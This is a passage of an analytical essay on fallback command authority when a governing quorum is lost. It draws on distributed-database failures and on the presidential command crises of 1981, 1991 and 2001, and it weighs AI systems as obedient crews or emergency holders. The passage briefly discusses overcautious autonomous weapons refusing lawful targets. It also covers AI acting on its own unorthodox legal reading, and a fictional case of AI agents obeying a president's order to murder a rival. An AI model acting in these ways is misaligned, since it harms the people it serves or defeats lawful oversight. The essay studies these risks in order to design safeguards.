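A false alarm also creates a second authority if the fallback appoints a successor while the original holder is alive. Majority quorums offer some protection because any two groups of three from the same five people share at least one person (3 + 3 − 5 = 1). If that person refuses to approve conflicting orders, the two groups cannot both issue them. Under a 2-of-5 rule, two pairs might have nobody in common, so they could issue valid orders that contradict each other.

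Fischer and colleagues used the same overlap in a procedure that always reaches a single decision if a majority of the machines are alive at the start and none stops along the way. It works even though no machine knows in advance which others are dead.

The protection fails if the shared person approves both orders, whether through treachery or inattention. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two groups share at least three people, who would all have to approve both orders, but losing two members would leave too few to approve any order.

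Alternates weaken the overlap further. Suppose the registrars mistakenly replace member 4, who is alive in a bunker with members 1 and 2. Those three can approve one order while members 3 and 5 and the alternate approve another. Each group fills three seats, and no one belongs to both. Renewing the key shares would not prevent this, because three members who missed the renewal together would still hold a matching set of old shares.

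A 2018 computing failure at GitHub, which hosts software projects, shows that one legitimate majority is not always enough. Copies of a program called Orchestrator, running at different sites, voted on which database servers should accept changes. On 21 October, maintenance work cut the main East Coast data centre off from the company's network hub for 43 seconds. The copies of the program on the West Coast and in an East Coast cloud service formed a quorum and moved authority to servers in the west, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

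The vote worked as configured, but the eastern servers had accepted a few seconds of changes that had not yet reached the west. The western servers then began accepting their own. Each coast had records that the other lacked, so engineers could not simply switch back. One busy database had 954 stranded changes. The western servers were also too far from the company's eastern applications for many functions to work properly.

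GitHub chose to protect the records rather than restore service quickly. Engineers spent hours rebuilding databases from backups, and the service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes. The company lost no user data, but reconciling the last changes took even longer. It later decided to stop Orchestrator from moving authority between regions.

With one signal a minute, a 43-second break would block at most one signal, so even the three-signal trigger would not have fired. The stranded changes are the harder problem, because a new command group would need to know what its predecessors ordered just before contact failed, and it is least likely to have received those orders. An AI system could help by keeping its own log and showing it to the new group before accepting any order.

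### Authority that expires

A lease, such as the 24-hour permit suggested for a stand-down, grants authority for a limited time. The holder must stop using that authority when the time runs out, and nobody else may take over until then. Successors can therefore wait for the lease to end, plus a small margin in case the clocks differ, without having to find out whether the holder is dead.

This would solve the problem of the three members in the bunker. If the AI rejected their signatures once their term had expired, the registrars could wait until then before seating alternates. The AI would have to check the time both when it receives an order and when it acts, or a delayed order could take effect under the next group. Its clock would also need protection, since anyone able to set it back could extend an old lease.

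A lease lets an enemy end a living quorum's authority by cutting its communications. Suppose the lease lasts 24 hours and the holders renew it every six. If they die, their successors must wait between 18 and 24 hours. If an enemy jams every renewal instead, the lease also lapses after 18 to 24 hours, because the AI receives the same silence in both cases. A shorter lease speeds up the handover, but it also reduces the time an enemy must keep jamming by the same amount.

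Selective jamming is a more serious danger than a day's pause. In the earlier bribery calculation, the attacker had to kill the people ahead of the corrupt alternates to promote them. Jamming those people until their leases lapsed would have the same effect, without any deaths to make the registrars suspicious. The registrars should therefore treat an expired lease as a reason to stop high-consequence functions, but require other evidence of death or incapacity before they fill a seat.

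### Restarting from one machine

When a database loses its quorum permanently, somebody has to rebuild it from outside. etcd, a database that commonly stores the settings of large computer clusters, can survive two permanent failures in a group of five servers. After a third, it accepts no more changes, which amounts to a stand-down.

etcd's *Disaster recovery* explains the way out. An operator takes a saved copy of the data from a single server, uses it to start a new group and lists whichever servers should belong to it. The new group gets a new identity, so survivors of the old one cannot join it by accident. Another option keeps the existing data and overwrites the membership list, but the guide strongly discourages it because the program crashes if old members are still running. OKD's *etcd disaster recovery*, written for a platform built on etcd, reduces the job to running one script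 on one healthy machine. The script creates a new group with a single member.

These procedures are sensible for a company whose servers have burned. They also let one person with administrator access do what previously required a majority, and that person decides whether the old members are really gone. The saved copy may also be out of date. If it contained the list of people allowed to command an AI, restoring it could reinstate an official whom the quorum had dismissed or a key it had cancelled.

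An operator who rebuilt such a database would still lack the members' shares of the signing key, so could not forge their approvals. But if the AI looked up its authorized commanders in the database, the operator could enter new names with new keys. The designers would have to keep the list of commanders somewhere no single operator could rewrite, and make the AI reject any change to it that the existing quorum had not signed.

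## Whether a fallback puts one person back in command

An operator who rebuilds a failed database from one machine gains power that used to require a majority. Something similar can happen in a government, even when nobody dies. On three occasions, a president could not command normally, and power in practice went somewhere other than where the law had put it. Ronald Reagan was in surgery, coup plotters had cut off Mikhail Gorbachev, and George W. Bush was travelling with unreliable phone lines.

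### Washington, March 1981

A gunman shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel at 2:30 p.m. on 30 March 1981. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, gathered senior officials in the White House Situation Room and put a tape recorder on the table. The Hoover Institution (2001) published extracts from the recordings with his commentary. Vice President George H. W. Bush was in the air over Texas and had no secure voice link.

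Legally, Reagan was still president, because nobody had transferred his powers. The White House counsel was preparing a temporary transfer, but Reagan had to make it in writing and he was unconscious. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet could have declared him unable to serve under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, but they did not. William Safire's 1983 newspaper column about that afternoon was titled "Ignoring Section 4".

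Two cabinet members thought they were in charge. Edwin Meese, a senior aide, telephoned from the hospital to say that "the national command authority" rested with Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, while Bush was away. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, announced that "the helm is right here" and told reporters that he was in control until Bush returned. Haig was wrong about the succession, because the Speaker and the president pro tempore came between Bush and him. But Weinberger was further down the line than both Haig and the treasury secretary, who was also in the room. Weinberger could raise the readiness of the forces, but the succession laws did not let him make a president's decisions. Officials had made much the same mistake about the secretary of defense when they reviewed the Furtherance instructions in 1964.

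Weinberger raised readiness by having bomber crews wait in their aircraft instead of their quarters, which would save about four minutes. The Pentagon had reported that the nearest Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than normal. Haig, who did not know about the order, told the press that there was no increased alert, and the two men argued about it when Haig came back downstairs.

The "football", the briefcase with the nuclear codes, normally stays near the president. A spare was in a closet in the military aide's office. Allen told CBS News that he had someone bring it to him and kept it under his papers all afternoon. Allen was not in the line of succession. Bush reached the White House at about 7 p.m., four and a half hours after the shooting.

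### Crimea and Moscow, August 1991

At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August 1991, the three officers guarding Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase at his holiday house in Crimea lost contact with Moscow. Generals apparently loyal to coup plotters had cut every line. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* cites an investigation by Valentin Stepankov, Russia's public prosecutor, which found that at least two other men had identical briefcases and could also authorize a launch. They were Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff.

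The officer on duty at the General Staff learned of the fault after 5 p.m., asked someone to look into it and went home. The next morning he heard that a landslide had caused it. He could stay calm because the forces could launch without Gorbachev. The briefcases sent codes that *authorized* a launch, but the military had the separate codes that *enabled* the missiles to fire. Stepankov concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB, the security service, had controlled the nuclear forces.

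Several experts feared that the plotters had all the launch codes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991). Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper soon after the coup that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes, and that he was in complete control of the arsenal. He had good reason to present himself as trustworthy once the coup had failed. If his account is true, he kept a plotter away from nuclear weapons by taking sole control of them. US Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about nuclear control on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

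The plotters had silenced the president themselves by cutting his telephone lines. If a rule had passed authority to the defence minister whenever the president stopped answering, this would have made Yazov the lawful commander.

### Washington, September 2001

An order to use force normally goes from the president to the secretary of defense and then to a military commander. The 9/11 Commission found that such orders took other routes on 11 September 2001. Vice President Dick Cheney reached the White House shelter's conference room shortly before 10 a.m. He and President George W. Bush both remembered a call soon afterwards in which Bush agreed that fighters could shoot down hijacked airliners. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of it. But there is no documentary evidence of the call, and two people taking notes near Cheney didn't record it.

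Cheney gave the order between 10:10 and 10:15, when an aide told him that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard any earlier discussion with the president and suggested that Cheney confirm the order. Cheney did so in a two-minute call logged at 10:18. The aircraft was United 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, but the Secret Service had been relying on a projection of its path. At about 10:30 Cheney authorized an attack on another intruder, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

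The order reached the north-eastern sector of NORAD, the North American air defence command, at 10:31. Officers there were unsure what pilots should do with it and did not pass it on, so the pilots over Washington and New York were told only to identify aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of planes.

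Other fighters had much more freedom. A Secret Service agent relayed instructions from the White House to General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base. Wherley told the pilots who took off from 10:42 onward to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney told the commission they had not known about these fighters. The commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about them that morning either.

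| | Authority in law | Power in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Reagan, who was unconscious | Weinberger, over the alert |
| 1991 | Gorbachev, whom plotters had cut off | Top generals and the KGB; Moiseyev alone, by his own account |
| 2001 | Bush, with orders going through Rumsfeld | Cheney over the order, air-defence officers over whether it reached their pilots, and a lead pilot from Andrews |

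### The fewest plotters

A designer can work out in advance how few people could misuse a command system together. Without a fallback, plotters need m members of the quorum. A fallback gives them a second route. Suppose that t people can force the trigger, for example by falsely certifying that members are dead, and that h holders must then agree on an order. If nobody belongs to both groups, the smallest successful plot has

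min(m, t + h)

people. Take a 4-of-7 quorum whose fallback gives authority to one general when one registrar declares the quorum lost. The smaller of 4 and 1 + 1 is 2, so two people can do what was supposed to take four. If the general can also declare the quorum lost, one is enough. More generally, when the two groups overlap, each plotter counts only once, and the total can be as low as the larger of t and h.

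Stopping a 4-of-7 quorum takes the loss of four members, but a single assassin might manage that. Because t counts plotters rather than victims, it can be 1 even if the trigger requires four real deaths. A patient plotter might instead wait for a foreign attack or a broken relay to activate the fallback, and the plot would then need only h people.

| Fallback for a 4-of-7 quorum | Fewest plotters | Same, once an outside event has activated it |
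|---|---|---|
| Stand-down | 4 | Nobody can give orders |
| One registrar and one general | 2 | 1 |
| One general who can declare the quorum lost | 1 | 1 |
| Two registrars and two holders | 4 | 2 |
| Two registrars and a refilled quorum | 4 | 4 |

The last column gives a stricter test. By this count, a fallback can make misuse easier unless h is at least m. Refilling the quorum passes because it still requires the same number of approvals. A smaller group of holders fails, although it may be able to act sooner.

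### From numbers of people to yearly risk

The formula treats everyone as equally hard to corrupt, and it ignores how often a plotter would get the chance. Suppose that in any one year there is a 0.1% chance that plotters capture the quorum, a 2% chance that the trigger fires falsely or because somebody forced it, and a 5% chance that the holder is willing to misuse power. All three figures are invented. If the events are independent, the risk of misuse is about

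0.1% + (2% × 5%) = 0.2%.

The fallback has doubled the risk, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the holder can force the trigger at will, the 2% chance of a trigger no longer limits the risk, and the total rises to 0.1% + 5%, or about 5%. That is about 25 times as high, even though the quorum and the holder are the same.

Most real arrangements would fall between the two. A general with friends among the technicians might force the trigger one time in five, which gives 0.1% + (20% × 5%) = 1.1%.

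Someone who trusts generals more might put the chance of a bad holder at 0.5% instead of 5%. The two totals would then be 0.11% and 0.6%, so the holder's control over the trigger would still matter more than any other factor in the calculation.

### Limits on the holder

Requiring more than one holder to agree makes misuse much less likely. Suppose any two of three holders must agree, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to misuse power. The chance that at least two are willing is then 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single holder.

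| Arrangement | Yearly chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| Quorum with no fallback | 0.10% |
| One holder, independent trigger | 0.20% |
| One holder who can force the trigger | 5.1% |
| Two of three holders, who can force the trigger together | 0.8% |
| Two of three holders, independent trigger | 0.11% |

Like any majority quorum, a 2-of-3 group is less likely than a single holder to be able to act after a heavy attack. If each holder has a 30% chance of surviving, the group has only a 22% chance of being able to act, compared with 30% for a single holder. The group also protects less against one-person control if one leader picks all three holders.

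With a single holder, making the trigger independent reduces the risk from 5.1% to 0.2%. Adding two holders but leaving the trigger under the holders' control reduces it only to 0.8%. But independence is hard to arrange. In 1991 the KGB controlled entry to Gorbachev's house and kept the relief watch of briefcase officers outside, so people checking on him would have needed their own way in as well as their own telephone line. The holder should not command the people who collect the evidence or own the network they use.

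Narrowing the delegated authority limits the damage its holder can do, but does not change these probabilities. Someone authorized only to intercept incoming missiles can fail to defend the country or shoot at the wrong aircraft, but cannot order soldiers into the capital.

An expiry time has to suit the emergency. A 24-hour fallback would have covered Bush's journey in 1981, but Gorbachev's briefcase was out of contact for more than three days. A short limit does little to stop a coup that needs only one night. It also doesn't stop a holder who can force the trigger again as soon as the authority expires, so a second term should require the agreement of different people.

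Publicity is an underrated safeguard, perhaps because nuclear planners prefer secrecy. If the system announces every activation on channels the holder cannot shut off, a member wrongly declared dead can object, and other officials can prepare to resist. Such announcements would have made the 1991 story about a landslide harder to maintain. But an enemy would also learn that the quorum has failed, which may be too dangerous during a war.

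A holder who expects an investigation may be more careful, but a successful usurper can appoint the investigators. Even where the courts survive, punishment afterwards is a weak check on governments. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, attribute this partly to legal immunities, the prospect of pardons and the government's greater resources.

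Review works better for honest mistakes, if somebody kept a record. NORAD officials testified in 2003 that they had heard about United 93's hijacking at 9:16, but the flight was still proceeding normally then, and the first notice came at 10:07, after the crash. Allen's 1981 tapes do not contain a conversation that Haig later gave as the background to his rush to the press room. The AI's log could serve as the record if the holder cannot edit it.

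### The case for a narrow fallback

Supporters of a fallback can reasonably say that it does not give one person general authority, because the formula applies to each kind of order separately. Suppose one official may order the interception of incoming missiles for 12 hours after a 4-of-7 quorum fails. A plot to misuse that order would need only one or two people, but a plot to order domestic deployments, mass surveillance or changes to the AI would still need four. Permission to shoot down missiles is of very little use to a would-be dictator, and it keeps missile defence working after the quorum fails.

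They can also point out that someone may take command even when no rule provides for it. Weinberger, Haig and Wherley all improvised, in good faith as far as the record shows, but nobody had written down how long their authority lasted or exactly what it covered. A limited fallback might leave less power with one person than the improvisation it replaces. This argument is strong for human forces, which may follow an official who sounds confident on the telephone, but weaker for an AI system that acts only on valid signatures.

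The main danger is that the holder of a narrow power will use it to gain more. For example, a holder who may install emergency software could use that permission to remove the expiry time. To prevent this, the holder should not be able to change the trigger, the list of holders, the scope or the expiry through any order or series of orders. Designers also have to check combinations of permissions. Permission to suspend keys and permission to replace suspended members are each modest, but a holder with both could choose a new quorum.

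A fallback's scope also has to be judged by the worst thing the holder can do. Even if the holder can order only nuclear retaliation, a single misuse could kill millions. The case for a narrow fallback therefore holds for missile defence or suspending a stolen key, but not for retaliation, where one holder would have single-point authority over the most dangerous decision.

### When software replaces the crews

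The count so far includes only the people who give orders, but human forces also need people to carry them out. In August 1991 the plotters had the defence minister and part of the KGB on their side, yet soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on demonstrators or disperse them, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The August Coup*. The National Security Archive also credits the army, whose key units eventually disobeyed orders, with a decisive part in defeating the coup. If an order needs the cooperation of c more people, the smallest plot that uses the fallback has t + h + c members, and obedient AI crews reduce c to zero.

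*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. An example with invented numbers shows why. If an illegal order passes through ten officers and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten copies of the same model will tend to react alike, so the chance of any refusal may stay near 10%. Models from different companies should behave less alike, although similar training could give them the same blind spots.

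Refusal can also do harm. The air-defence officers who held back Cheney's order in 2001 did so out of confusion rather than defiance, and this did no harm only because there was nothing left to shoot down. The 9/11 Commission doubted that NORAD could have stopped United 93 even if the plane had kept flying. An AI crew would pass on a valid order within seconds, which is an advantage when the order is right.

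AI crews could also refuse more reliably than people do. If developers trained a model to reject illegal orders, and the training worked, every copy would reject them, including those in posts that a frightened young conscript would otherwise hold. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* for building such systems, above all for government. They contrast them with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that suits the person they work for.

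One of their fictional examples involves a crisis channel much like a fallback. In 2032 an American president has AI advisers that can send orders directly down the military chain of command in case she cannot reach the secretary of defense. She uses the channel to have a team of AI agents kill her election opponent by hacking his self-driving campaign bus and steering it off a bridge. Better authentication would not have saved him, because the president was the channel's rightful user. A quorum might have, unless enough of its members agreed to the murder. Law-following agents should refuse the order whoever approves it, because their limits cover what they may do as well as whom they obey.

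### AI as the holder

If AI can refuse illegal orders, an AI system could hold emergency authority instead of a general. It would defend the country and continue lawful work until a new quorum took over. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan do not propose this, but their article addresses many of the questions it would raise.

When an AI is the holder, h is the number of people who can change its instructions, rather than zero. If one engineer can install an update without anyone else's approval, that engineer is the holder, whatever the law provides. Locking the instructions when the quorum fails would remove this power, but then nobody could correct a mistake until the quorum returned.

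The AI's reading of the law is another way in. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several options, and each gives somebody influence over the result:

| How the AI decides what is legal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| It uses its own judgment | It may reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it |
| It predicts what a court would decide | Many rules that bind the executive never come before a court |
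| It accepts the president's interpretation | An acting president could redefine what the AI will do |
| It follows any federal district judge's ruling | One judge could change the behaviour of every such system |

One proposal is for a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, to hear disputes about the law that governs these systems. If the panel had three members and decided by majority, plotters would need to win over at least two of them, and they wouldn't know in advance which judges to approach. This is a clear improvement in peacetime, but after an attack on the capital the judges might take days to assemble.

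A decapitation would also raise some of the hardest legal questions. If a cabinet secretary and a new Speaker both claimed to be acting president, the AI would in effect choose between them by deciding whom to obey. The safer course would be to refuse high-consequence orders from both until a court or the claimants settled the matter, but then the country would be relying on a stand-down again.

Laws can change after the trigger as well. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI which rigorously follows the law could become a tool of repression in an autocracy. A usurper who could issue valid emergency decrees could control such a system without reprogramming it. One possible safeguard is for the AI to ignore any new decree that would widen its own powers or those of the person commanding it. That might lead it to disregard lawful acts of a surviving legislature, though a delay of a few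 days would probably be tolerable.

All of this assumes that the AI follows the law, which O'Keefe and colleagues say existing training methods do not strongly guarantee. Participants in the 2025 workshop raised the opposite problem, that an autonomous weapon too cautious about the laws of war might refuse a lawful target and endanger the people relying on it. They also asked whether an AI should follow a law's wording or its purpose, a question human judges have never settled. A general faces the same choice for one command, but an AI's answer could apply to every system that runs it.

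### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary if enemies deployed them first, and that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

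Supporters of handing control to machines argue that refusing to do so can lead to deaths. They say, for example, that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. For fallbacks, the argument is strongest in missile defence, where there is no time to wait for a human successor.

Opponents worry about losing control gradually. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, an article for Newsweek. A fallback makes their worry more serious because it would transfer power when the people best placed to take it back were dead or out of contact.

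Amodei rejected Axios's account of his position the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning while they built much the same products. Anthropic told Axios that it trained its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, although he had pointed to his essays and interviews arguing for democratic oversight.

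The two sides may be closer than they sounded. Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Wang and Altman objected to the first.

The distinction between performing a task and governing is useful for judging a fallback, but incomplete. Intercepting missiles for 12 hours under rules that a quorum approved is a task, while choosing between two rival presidents is governing. Retaliation has a definite beginning and end, like a task, but an AI that ordered it would be making one of the gravest decisions a government can make, on behalf of survivors who could neither stop the AI nor vote it out.
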